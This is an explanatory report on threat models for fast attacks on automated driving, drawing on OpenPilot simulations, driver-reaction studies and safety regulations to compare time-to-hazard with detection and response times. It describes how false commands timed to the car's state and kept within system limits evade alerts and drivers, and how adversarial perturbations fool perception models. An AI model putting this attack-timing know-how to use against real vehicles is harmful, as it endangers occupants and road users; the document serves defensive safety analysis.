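# Fast, severe attacks on automated driving: threat models and what they require of defences

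## How an automated car drives, and where an attacker can interfere

In an automated car, a computer reads the sensors many times a second and uses the readings to compute steering, acceleration and braking commands. An attacker who falsifies the readings or the commands can make the car leave its lane or close in on the vehicle ahead. Some attacks do this so quickly that the car crashes before a person or a safety mechanism can respond.

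Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) simulated such a case in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. Their car ran OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners fit to ordinary cars, and cruised at 60 mph on a left-hand bend with a guardrail close on its right. False commands turned the steering to the right. On average the car reached a hazardous position 1.63 seconds later, and it crashed in all 240 runs. The simulated driver noticed an abnormal command within a hundredth of a second, faster than any real driver would, but took 2.5 seconds to act, the average figure in the literature, and prevented none of the crashes. At 60 mph a car covers about 44 metres in 1.63 seconds and 67 metres in 2.5 seconds.

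OpenPilot's designers limit how sharply the system may steer, so that a wrong command needs at least a second to carry the car well off its path. That is too short for the average driver to react. When Zhou and colleagues kept the false commands within tighter limits, to pass the system's own checks, the hazard came after 1.39 seconds and the car again crashed every time. Steering to the left within the same limits was much less dangerous, leading to a hazard in 90 of 240 runs and to one crash. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking and the checks in the hardware that links OpenPilot to the car. The hardware checks might have blocked the larger commands, so a complete car could do better than the simulated software and driver.

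### Once round the control loop

The steering command in that case comes at the end of a chain of computation. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order. In the sensing stage, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) observe the surroundings, while satellite positioning, wheel sensors and motion sensors track the car itself. Perception software uses these data to identify other road users, estimate their position and speed, and find the drivable road. Prediction software then estimates how those road users will move over the next few seconds. Planning software computes a path and speed for the car, and control software converts that plan into commands for the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels, open the throttle and apply the brakes.

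As the car moves, its sensors pick up a slightly different scene and the chain starts again. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the system estimates a state *x*ₜ at each cycle *t* and issues an action *u*ₜ, and the car enters a new state *x*ₜ₊₁. They call a sequence of actions unsafe if carrying it out in a given sequence of states eventually brings the car into a hazard. Whether an action is dangerous therefore depends on the car's state, since hard acceleration that does little harm on an empty road causes a collision behind a slower lorry.

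The stages run at different speeds. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of attacks on lane centring, reports that OpenPilot detects lane lines 20 times a second and sends steering messages 100 times a second. In the 1.63 seconds of the opening case, it would therefore detect lane lines about 32 times and send about 160 steering messages. Newer and larger models have trouble running this fast. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that handles images and language together and outputs driving actions. Acting 20 times a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each step, but the model needed 89 to 169 milliseconds, or 32 when it reused earlier computation. Its slower reasoning runs only five times a second, which allows about eight rounds during an attack as short as the one above.

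### Modular systems and end-to-end driving models

In a modular system, the stages are separate pieces of software, and engineers can test or replace each one separately. An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or control commands. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced the whole chain from camera to actuation.

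The two designs have since become harder to tell apart. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems labelled end-to-end still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space around the car. They consider these systems end-to-end because engineers train all the parts together for the final driving task.

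Neither design stops an error from spreading through the system. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a modular system that misclassifies a traffic light, plans the wrong path as a result and risks a collision. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, are more worried about the trend towards end-to-end models, because camera input may then determine the car's behaviour directly. The practical difference is probably what a defender can inspect. A modular system passes on readable quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, which a defender can check against a second sensor. An end-to-end model has such quantities only if its designers chose to keep them.

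A model trained on good human driving can stray into situations that were rare in its training data, where its errors compound. Guan and colleagues describe this problem in ordinary driving, but an attacker could also cause it with a brief perturbation. The errors could then continue to compound after the attack stops.

### Three driver-assistance functions

Most experiments on fast attacks concern functions that drivers can already buy. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, put the number of passenger cars with such functions at over 17 million worldwide.

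Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic. It detects the vehicle ahead, estimates its distance and relative speed, computes several possible speed profiles, and selects the one with the lowest speed and risk. A controller then works out how much throttle or brake the car needs to follow that profile. Some makers rely on cameras for detection, and others combine cameras and radar. If the system overestimates the distance or speed of the vehicle ahead, the car will accelerate towards it even if every later step works correctly.

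Lane centring does the same for the car's position within its lane. The software finds the lane lines, computes a steering angle that keeps the car between them, and sends small steering changes to the actuators.

Automatic emergency braking activates when a collision looks imminent, and usually works together with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver. It may miss cruise control's errors because it commonly relies on the same detection of the vehicle ahead. In 2025 simulations by Zhou and colleagues, false camera data still caused hazards in 82.6% of attacks with emergency braking, collision warnings and a simulated driver all active. The random perturbations and the established attack method tested for comparison all failed under the same conditions, so these safeguards do stop many attacks. Emergency braking responds to obstacles ahead, so it offers little protection when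 a car drifts sideways out of its lane.

### Who takes over when the system fails?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For security, the difference that matters is who takes over when the system fails. Up to Level 2, the driver does. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road at all times and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, within the area and conditions its makers designed it for. At Level 5, it must be able to do so anywhere.

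A car's automation level indicates little about how well it drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a whole journey, but it remains Level 2 because the driver is responsible for supervising it. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's robotaxis use the same end-to-end architecture. A false input that works on one system might well work on the other, but the person able to correct the error would be different, or there would be nobody to correct it.

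Some cars now in service have no human driver. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a filing by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial use in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that they meet federal safety standards. *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel* (Ewing, 2026) reported that the vehicles Texas had authorised Tesla to run included 45 Cybercabs. According to KIRO 7's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, federal regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox in July 2026 to charge for rides, subject to state and local approval. Zoox, whose van has no driver's seat, had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025.

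Ewing notes that staff in a command centre can intervene if the software makes a mistake. That helps when a car is stuck at a junction, but staff could probably do little against an attack that lasts a second and a half. A remote worker needs at least as long as a driver to grasp the situation, and the connection adds delay, so the defence has to be in the car.

None of this makes robotaxis more dangerous than human drivers overall. For *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* ("The biggest risk of driverless taxis is hackers"), 林 (2026) interviewed Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin. She ranked hacking as the largest risk but still thought well-supported automated cars might be five or even ten times as safe as people, who get tired and look at their phones.

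### Perturbations, and what the attacker knows

A perturbation is any change that an attacker makes to a sensor input, a model's input, an internal message or a control command. An adversarial perturbation is one designed to make a trained model produce a wrong output. In the standard formulation, for an image *x* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*) in the way the attacker wants. A bound on the size of δ keeps the change inconspicuous. Digital perturbations alter the image data and can be invisible to a person. Physical perturbations, such as stickers on a traffic sign, must keep working as distance, angle and light change.

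Fooling the model is not enough to cause a crash. Zhou and colleagues observe that an attacker can change the label a network gives to the vehicle ahead without much effect on cruise control, because the planner depends on distance and relative speed. Wang (2024), in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, found that commercial systems may store a traffic sign's location after detecting it. In his example, an attack hides a sign from the model half the time, but the system as a whole never misses it. The same memory helps an attacker who is trying to make a non-existent sign appear.

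What an attacker can do also depends on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and trained parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker can at most observe the model's output for a given input. Black-box attackers commonly design the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Wang tested attacks of this kind on commercial sign-recognition systems.

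Assuming that an attacker has white-box knowledge may be less generous for cars than it sounds, because the attacker can buy or rent a vehicle that runs the same software as the target and study it, and some driving software is open source. Zhou and colleagues assume full knowledge for these reasons.

### Three kinds of access

Knowledge is useless to an attacker without access. The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of access, which differ in what the attacker can change and how many cars are at risk.

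| Access | What the attacker can change | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software inside the car | Camera images, model outputs, control commands | Potentially a whole fleet |
| Wireless or network connection | Data in transit, such as camera images, radar and position readings, or control commands | One car |
| Objects and signals outside the car | Only what the sensors pick up | One car at a time |

An attacker has the most power when running software inside the car. The steering attack at the start of this section belongs in this row. It would use malicious code that reads the car's internal messages, waits for a dangerous moment and then replaces the commands. Such code could reach many cars at once through a compromised software update.

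An attacker with a network connection can read and alter messages between the car's components without changing the driving software. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider the defences against forged internal messages and false satellite-positioning signals relatively mature. In 2022, however, Zhou and colleagues wrote that most vehicles on the road lacked encryption and intrusion detection on their internal networks, because these defences need computing power and vehicle control has tight timing. Both can be true, because a defence can be well developed but missing from most cars. Network access can also lead to the first kind of access, if the intruder uses a wireless connection to install software.

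A more powerful attack is not always more likely to succeed. A false control command bypasses perception and planning and acts on the car almost immediately, but Zhou and colleagues expect safety mechanisms or the driver to notice it sooner than a subtle change to the camera image. The effect of the camera attack has to persist through every later stage of the loop, but those stages process its result as genuine data.

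An attacker outside the car can work only through its sensors. Such an attack affects one car at a time, although an object left beside the road could affect each vulnerable car that passes. A car that uses several types of sensor can still be attacked this way. Wang shaped a traffic cone so that both camera and lidar detection would miss it. In simulation, a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, crashed in all 100 runs with that cone and in none with an ordinary one.

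## The time between a perturbation and a crash

Whatever access the attacker has, the attack must bring the car into a hazard before the driver or a safety mechanism corrects it. Zhou and colleagues lay this out on a timeline. Some time after the attack starts, the driving system detects it or the driver senses that something is wrong. One of them then begins to respond, for example by braking. The defence works if the response is complete before the hazard would have occurred.

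Time-to-hazard runs from the start of the attack to the hazard, and it is all the time the defender has. Detection time, from the start of the attack until somebody or something notices it, uses up part of it. Reaction time follows, from noticing to starting to act, and then mitigation time, which the corrective action takes to complete. The defender's condition is therefore:

detection time + reaction time + mitigation time < time-to-hazard

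An attacker can violate this condition with a subtle perturbation, which takes longer to detect, or a violent one, which shortens the time to the hazard. In the steering attack on the left-hand bend, the hazard occurred before the simulated driver touched the controls. In other cases, the driver may already be braking when the hazard occurs but have started too late to finish.

Zhou and colleagues count leaving the lane, following too closely and stopping for no reason as hazards, and only about half of the hazards in their main set of simulations ended in a collision. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary if the time-to-hazard comes from an unresisted attack. A correction starts delaying the hazard immediately, so a defender who narrowly misses the condition may still save the car.

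### Leaving the lane

However wrong the steering command, a car needs time to move sideways. If it starts in the middle of its lane and accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a*, it covers a distance *d* = ½*at*² in time *t*. It therefore reaches the edge of the lane after

*t* = √(2*d*/*a*)

A car 1.74 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a car changing lanes should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration beyond what the bend requires. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) gives the regulatory ceiling for driver assistance as 3 m/s². With that 0.9-metre margin, the car leaves its lane after 1.34 seconds at 1 m/s² and after 0.77 seconds at 3 m/s².

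OpenPilot's rule that a wrong command should need at least a second falls between these values. A car that drifts 0.9 metres in exactly one second is accelerating sideways at 1.8 m/s².

Limiting the steering further adds little time, because the time grows only with the square root of the reduction. To give a driver 2.5 seconds before the car leaves its lane, designers would have to cap lateral acceleration at 0.29 m/s². At that limit, a car travelling at 100 km/h could follow only bends with a radius of more than about 2.7 kilometres. A fixed limit that protects the average driver in Zhou and colleagues' simulations would leave the system unable to drive on most roads.

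The formula assumes that the car reaches full sideways acceleration instantly. Real steering takes a few tenths of a second to build up, which is probably one reason why Zhou and colleagues' steering attacks took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to cause a hazard. But few cars are exactly in the middle of the lane. One that starts 30 centimetres closer to the line leaves the lane after 1.10 seconds at the lower acceleration and 0.63 seconds at the higher.

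The correction has to begin well before the car reaches the line, because by then it is moving sideways and needs room to stop drifting. Suppose the driver steers back exactly as hard as the attack steered away. The car then drifts as far during the correction as it did before it, so the correction must start within √(*d*/*a*). That is 0.95 seconds at 1 m/s² and 0.55 seconds at 3 m/s². A harsher correction could start later, though never after the car has left the lane. (In the gentler case the correction takes another 0.95 seconds. The total of 1.90 seconds is longer than the time-to-hazard of 1.34, yet the car stays in its lane, because the correction has delayed the hazard.)

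### Running into the vehicle ahead

Collisions with the vehicle in front take longer to develop. In one of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios, a car cruising at 60 mph approaches another doing 35 mph, 50 metres ahead, so the gap is closing at 11.2 metres per second. If an attack now makes the faster car accelerate at 2 m/s², the most OpenPilot allows, the gap shrinks by 11.2*t* + *t*² metres in *t* seconds and reaches zero after about 3.4 seconds.

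At constant speed the collision would have come after 4.5 seconds, so the false acceleration brings it forward by only about a second. The attack does more damage by suppressing the braking, since a working cruise control would have slowed down for the other vehicle. The hazard, following too closely, begins before the collision at 3.4 seconds.

A driver who starts braking after 2.5 seconds has 15.8 metres left and is closing at 16.2 metres per second. To avoid the collision, the car must lose all of that closing speed within the remaining gap. This takes 16.2² / (2 × 15.8), or about 8.3 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The required braking depends heavily on when the driver starts:

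| Braking starts after | Gap left | Closing speed | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 33.8 m | 13.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s² |
| 1.8 s | 26.6 m | 14.8 m/s | 4.1 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 15.8 m | 16.2 m/s | 8.3 m/s² |
| 2.8 s | 10.9 m | 16.8 m/s | 12.9 m/s² |

Fairly ordinary braking at 1.3 seconds is enough to avoid the collision, but at 2.8 seconds no ordinary car can brake hard enough, even though the collision is still more than half a second away.

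These figures assume that the attack ends when the driver intervenes and that the brakes reach full force at once. If the car coasted for half a second before the brakes took hold, the driver who acted at 2.5 seconds would need to decelerate at about 17 m/s², twice what the tyres can deliver. Zhou and colleagues' simulated driver presses the pedal even more gradually, reaching half of full braking only after 1.2 seconds. A real driver who acts at 2.5 seconds would therefore probably hit the vehicle ahead, though at a lower speed than without braking.

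### How quickly drivers react

Much therefore depends on whether the 2.5-second figure is right. Zhou and colleagues did not measure it themselves. They describe it as covering both perception and reaction, so it may overlap with the detection period in their timeline.

For someone driving manually, 2.5 seconds is slow. Drawing on a review of 160 sources by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Paula and colleagues expect a driver to brake within 0.8 to 1.3 seconds of an urgent, surprising event and to steer within 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

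Drivers usually react more slowly when using driver assistance. In an experiment by Young that Paula and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake when the assistance failed to respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Adding that delay to the manual range gives 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. This sum is rough because it combines different experiments, but it makes 2.5 seconds a plausible braking delay. In the forward case above, delays in this range correspond to anything from firm braking to an unavoidable collision. However, in another study that Paula and colleagues cite, drivers who had experience with a system and knew its limits could brake as quickly as in manual driving.

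For steering, 2.5 seconds looks too long. In a study by Shen and colleagues, again as cited by Paula and colleagues, a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers using assistance took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those driving manually. Doing something else at the same time added as much as 0.3 seconds.

Paula and colleagues tested 32 drivers, half of whom had experience with driver assistance, in a motion simulator built around a shortened VW Golf. The simulated system drove nearly nine kilometres without a fault, then entered a bend that it could not follow within its lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s². It ran wide into the oncoming lane when another car was 2.75 seconds from colliding with it. The researchers had copied this behaviour from road tests of VW and Tesla systems. One participant distrusted the system and steered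 through the bend by hand, and the other 31 all crossed the centre line.

Of those 31 drivers, 29 had their hands on or between their knees, because the system let them take their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds. After the car began to cross the line, the drivers took 0.37 seconds on average to start moving their hands. They took another 0.44 seconds to bring their hands to the wheel and start steering, a phase that manual driving does not have and that Paula and colleagues call the hands-on time. Turning the wheel as far as needed took 0.65 seconds more. Allowing for statistical uncertainty in each phase, the researchers arrive at a total of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including 0.34 to 0.54 seconds of hands-on time. These ranges describe the average driver, and individuals varied more widely.

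Zhou and colleagues count only the first two phases as reaction time and treat turning the wheel as part of mitigation. By that definition, these drivers reacted in about 0.81 seconds, a third of the figure in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. However, the conditions were close to ideal. The drivers were 29 years old on average, had no distractions, and could see a car coming towards them.

Even this faster driver would almost certainly fail to keep an attacked car in its lane. In the gentler lane-departure case, a correction as strong as the attack has to begin within 0.95 seconds. That leaves the driver 0.14 seconds to notice the attack, during which the car moves about one centimetre sideways. In the 3 m/s² case, the driver cannot begin to steer in time.

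The drivers in the simulator noticed the problem much later. All of them reported realising they had to act when the car was close to the centre line or about to cross it. The system's warning came 0.35 seconds after the crossing, too late to prompt them. They began to react at about the moment of the hazard, and the car then spent 1.9 seconds and 40 metres in the oncoming lane. For a driver who can rely only on the car's movement, detection time may matter more than reaction time. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that when the false commands stayed within tighter limits, the simulated driver prevented almost none of the hazards, even in attacks that took longer than 2.5 seconds, because nothing had looked abnormal.

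Drivers may not gain time from seeing an attack, such as a suspicious patch on the road, because they may not recognise it as one. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed 100 American car owners images of a doctored stop sign and of a dirty-looking road patch designed to mislead lane detection, then showed each of them a video of one of the attacks. Participants could tell the altered images from the clean ones, but they overestimated how well the software would cope, especially with the patch. After the videos, they did not believe that either event was the result of an attack, and the researchers suggest that people mistake such a patch for ice or water. The survey was online and measured no reaction times, but it suggests that most drivers would drive over the patch without preparing to take over.

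### When drivers make the wrong move

In the cases so far, the right response has been obvious: brake or steer back. When an attack makes the car brake for an obstacle that is not there, the driver needs a response that drivers have never practised. In the second part of their experiment, Paula and colleagues had the emergency braking system mistake a turning vehicle for a stationary one in the car's path. The car braked hard with a truck behind it, and the driver had to press the accelerator to cancel the braking.

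Of the 32 drivers, 25 did not press the accelerator before the car came to a stop. Nine of them never moved their right foot, nine put it on the accelerator but did not press, and seven pressed the brake. The seven drivers who did press the accelerator took 0.82 seconds on average to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal, and five of them hesitated on the way.

Lack of time does not explain well why most drivers failed to cancel the false braking. The braking system had to achieve at least 5 m/s², and a car braking at that rate takes 5.6 seconds to stop from the assistance system's target speed of 100 km/h. The 16 experienced drivers had read a sheet explaining how to cancel false braking, but only two of them did so, compared with five of the other 16. The groups are too small to show that reading the sheet made things worse, but it clearly did not prepare people to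 act. For an attack of this kind, an average reaction time describes only the few drivers who find the right response, so a threat model that relies on driver intervention also needs to estimate how many drivers would intervene correctly.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car engineers already work with a quantity much like time-to-hazard. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers electrical and electronic failures. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

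The standard uses a minimum time-to-hazard, whereas Zhou and colleagues report averages. The minimum is better for defence, because a mechanism that only just meets the average will be too late for roughly half of the attacks.

The standard requires engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it among the parts of the system, but gives them very little guidance on how to do so, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). Engineers can record precisely when a fault starts, but they still rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Calculating the interval from the vehicle's motion, as *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) does for commercial trucks, can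 make the estimate more objective.

*Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how to calculate the time available to restore failed steering. The automatic steering stops working in the middle of a bend, the wheels return to straight ahead, and the car continues in a straight line until it crosses the lane marking. The time available is the interval from the failure to the crossing, minus half a second for the car to settle once the steering works again.

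| Bend | Calculated interval | Interval in simulator | Time left to restore steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m radius, 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m radius, 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m radius, 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 0.24 s |

The simple lane-departure formula gives nearly the same answer. A car needs about 2.0 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow the widest of these bends at 100 km/h. If it suddenly loses that acceleration, it drifts 0.88 metres towards the outside in 0.93 seconds, close to the 0.99 seconds that Kaihara and colleagues calculated. Their calculation was much less accurate on a very tight turn at 20 km/h, giving 0.59 seconds where the simulator gave 1.23, because the wheels took longer to straighten. The simple calculation is therefore good enough for fast roads, and in these tests it erred on the side of caution by underestimating the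 time.

Kaihara and colleagues' prototype responded well within even the shortest of these limits. It had a standby controller that constantly ran the same computation as the main one. When they made the main controller fail, the standby took over within 10 milliseconds, and the car's path did not change. That speed depends on the failure being easy to recognise. If both controllers received the same false sensor data, they would compute the same wrong steering angle and nothing would trigger a switch. An attack may also leave less time than a failure, because a false command can steer the car towards the outside of the bend, while a failed motor lets it run straight on.

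### Ten seconds to take over

Driver assistance has no set handover period, since the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 provides a handover period through a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. The system must issue this demand immediately when it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

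Ten seconds is 7 to 13 times as long as the lane departures calculated above, and about three times as long as the forward collision. A car travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits for these systems, covers 361 metres in that time. The period suits situations such as approaching roadworks, where the system can still drive safely. The regulation requires the system to keep driving during the handover, so under attack the car would spend those ten seconds under the control of a system acting on false data.

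The regulation does allow for faster responses. After a severe failure, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent and gentler braking cannot prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. Both provisions depend on the system recognising the failure or the imminent collision, and an attack that makes the road look clear removes the reason to brake. The definition of a severe failure also excludes most faults in a single sensor, unless something else affects safe operation. Even if the system detected a false reading from one camera, it might therefore issue only a transition demand.

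A transition demand is useless in a car without a driver. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, some last-minute changes to the text for approving such vehicles amended the fallback requirements.

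Regulation No. 157 gives some idea of how quickly a system can respond without a driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds a threshold calculated from the closing speed. The formula amounts to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds, less than half the reaction time of the drivers in the simulator. In the forward case, braking at that rate would have to begin within 2.2 seconds, leaving the system about 1.9 seconds to detect the attack. If it could correct the steering after the same delay, it would have 0.6 seconds to detect the gentler lane departure and 0.2 seconds for the sharper one. At OpenPilot's rate of 20 lane detections a second, 0.2 seconds is four camera frames.

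## How the choice of moment changes the outcome

The crash times calculated so far are all for a car that is already vulnerable, either because it is closing on slower traffic or because it has less than a metre to spare in its lane. The same false command may do no harm at another moment.

Take the forward case again, in which a car at 60 mph approaches another doing 35 mph. Suppose an attacker makes the faster car accelerate at 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds and then stops. The car ends up 5 m/s faster and about 6 metres further along the road than it would have been at constant speed. Whether that matters depends on the gap at the start:

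| Gap when the attack starts | Gap when it ends | Braking then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 65.8 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 70 m | 35.8 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 15.8 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | Collision after 2.2 s | None possible |

OpenPilot can brake at up to 3.5 m/s². If the attack starts at 100 metres, that is enough for the cruise control to recover by itself, and the people in the car feel little more than a surge. At 70 metres it is not quite enough, and at 30 metres the car crashes before the attack ends.

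A command creates a hazard only when the vehicle is in a state that makes the command unsafe. Zhou and colleagues identified such states with a hazard analysis, a method for working out when a control action could lead to harm. Acceleration is unsafe when the car is close behind a slower vehicle. Braking is unsafe at speed when nothing ahead requires it, and steering to one side is unsafe when the car is already near that edge of its lane. The group's later analysis of acceleration covered four combinations of gap and relative speed, and found a hazard only when the gap was both short and shrinking.

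Anyone who knows what driver assistance is supposed to do can draw up such a list, and it applies to any system with the same functions. Using the list is harder, because the attacker has to know the car's speed, lane position and the gap ahead while the car is moving. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume the attacker has access to sensor data or internal messages.

### Timed attacks against random ones

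In their 2022 simulations, Zhou and colleagues ran OpenPilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car cruised at 60 mph towards a vehicle that started 50, 70 or 100 metres ahead. That vehicle either held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. In each of these four scenarios, the researchers tested six types of false command 60 times each, for a total of 1,440 attacks timed according to the car's state.

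The comparison set consists of 14,400 attacks with a random start and a random duration of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Two smaller sets separate the effect of the start from that of the duration. The simulated driver was alert in all of them.

| Start | Duration | Runs | Hazards | Crashes | Mean time-to-hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 14,400 | 39.8% | 22.9% | 1.61 s |
| Random | Fixed at 2.5 s | 1,440 | 53.5% | 35.8% | 1.49 s |
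| Timed | Random | 1,440 | 26.9% | 23.1% | 1.92 s |
| Timed | Timed | 1,440 | 83.4% | 44.5% | 2.43 s |

Fully timed attacks caused roughly twice as many hazards and crashes as random attacks. The two also differed in command size, because the random attacks used the largest commands that OpenPilot accepts, while the fully timed attacks used gentler ones. Timed attacks with the larger commands caused hazards in 76.6% of runs and crashes in 55.0%, so most of the increase in hazards comes from timing. The gentler commands added a few more hazards, mainly because the driver did not notice them, and reduced the number of crashes.

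The third row shows, surprisingly, that attacks with a well-chosen start but a random duration caused fewer hazards than attacks with a random start and duration. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the timed attack starts as soon as the state becomes dangerous, when the hazard is still some way off, so a short attack ends too early. A random start may sometimes fall later, when the car is already close to the hazard.

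Timing also affected how often the system raised an alert. Of the 1,201 hazards from the fully timed attacks, 1,197 (99.7%) came without any alert, compared with 54% of those from the fully random attacks. The gentler commands probably explain much of this difference, since they stayed within the alert limits. The forward collision warning never sounded. OpenPilot bases it on the braking command, which the attacker controlled.

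### The critical time window

For false acceleration, Zhou and colleagues plotted the outcome of individual attacks against their start time and duration. Attacks that began earlier than about 24 or 25 seconds into the run caused no hazard, however long they lasted. After that point, an attack caused a hazard only if it lasted at least 1.5 seconds.

The plot covers start times from 5 to 35 seconds. If the window stays open until the end of that range, it covers about a third of the start times. About half of the random durations are long enough, so a random attack would then start in the window and last long enough roughly one time in six. Based on the gap calculation above, the window probably opens so late because the car has enough room early in the run to recover once the attack ends.

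The overall hazard rate for random attacks is 39.8%, much higher than one in six. Steering attacks probably account for much of the difference. A car is never more than a metre or so from the edge of its lane, so a steering attack at almost any moment at speed may be enough to cause a hazard.

### More hazards, but slower ones

It seems odd that the better-timed attacks took longer on average to cause a hazard, 2.43 seconds against 1.61. The mean covers only the runs in which a hazard occurred, so it depends on which types of attack succeeded. These are the results for the fully timed attacks, with 240 runs of each type:

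| False command | Hazards | Crashes | Mean time-to-hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.03 s |
| Braking | 96.2% | 0% | 2.77 s |
| Steering left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.33 s |
| Steering right | 100% | 100% | 1.39 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 100% | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Braking and steering | 100% | 0% | 2.77 s |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the longer mean to acceleration attacks, which take effect slowly and succeeded more often when timed. This explains only part of the difference, because without the 160 acceleration hazards the mean is still 2.03 seconds, well above 1.61. The two types of attack that involved braking contributed another 471 hazards, averaging 2.77 seconds. The gentler commands also raised the mean, since the timed attacks with larger commands averaged 2.04 seconds.

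A fast attack is therefore not necessarily an effective one. Steering left was among the fastest attacks but caused one crash in 240 runs, while acceleration was the slowest and caused 160. Ranking these attacks by time-to-hazard alone would put them in the wrong order. Ranking them by number of hazards alone would too, because false braking nearly always caused a hazard but never a crash. A car that stops for no reason is hit only if the driver behind fails to stop, which depends on the traffic.

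An attack's speed mattered most for whether the driver could prevent the hazard. Steering attacks, alone or combined with acceleration, caused a hazard in under 1.7 seconds on average, and the simulated driver prevented none of them. When attacks used the larger commands, which the driver could notice, the driver averted the original hazard in 200 of 240 acceleration attacks and 141 of 240 braking attacks.

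Even successful interventions could create new hazards. The driver's reaction did so in 160 of the 240 acceleration runs, for example by stopping the car in the middle of the lane. Crashes fell by half, but 83.3% of runs still involved a hazard. The simulated driver responded to sudden acceleration only by braking hard, so a real driver who braked and then drove on might have avoided many of these new hazards.

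### How far the 2022 results carry over to a real car

Even without an attack, the simulated car crossed a lane line 0.46 times a second on average, or about 23 times in a 50-second run. Zhou and colleagues call this a defect in the control software. None of these crossings counted as a hazard, and the car never crashed without an attack, but this wandering creates many opportunities for a steering attack. There would probably be fewer with a system that stayed in the middle of its lane.

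The left-hand bend and the guardrail on the right also favoured the attacker, so the 100% crash rate for steering right was due as much to the dangerous location as to a weakness in the software.

The missing hardware checks might have blocked the random attacks, which all used the larger commands, but not the fully timed attacks, which stayed within the checks' limits. That would have widened the gap between timed and random attacks.

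The most serious omission is automatic emergency braking, which the group added in a later study.

### Adding emergency braking

The 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues covers only cruise control. The attacker falsifies the camera image so that the vehicle ahead appears further away than it is, and the car accelerates towards it. The simulations again used OpenPilot, a speed of 60 mph and the same four behaviours of the vehicle ahead, which started 75 metres away. The researchers ran each attack method 1,000 times and counted an attack as successful only if the cars collided.

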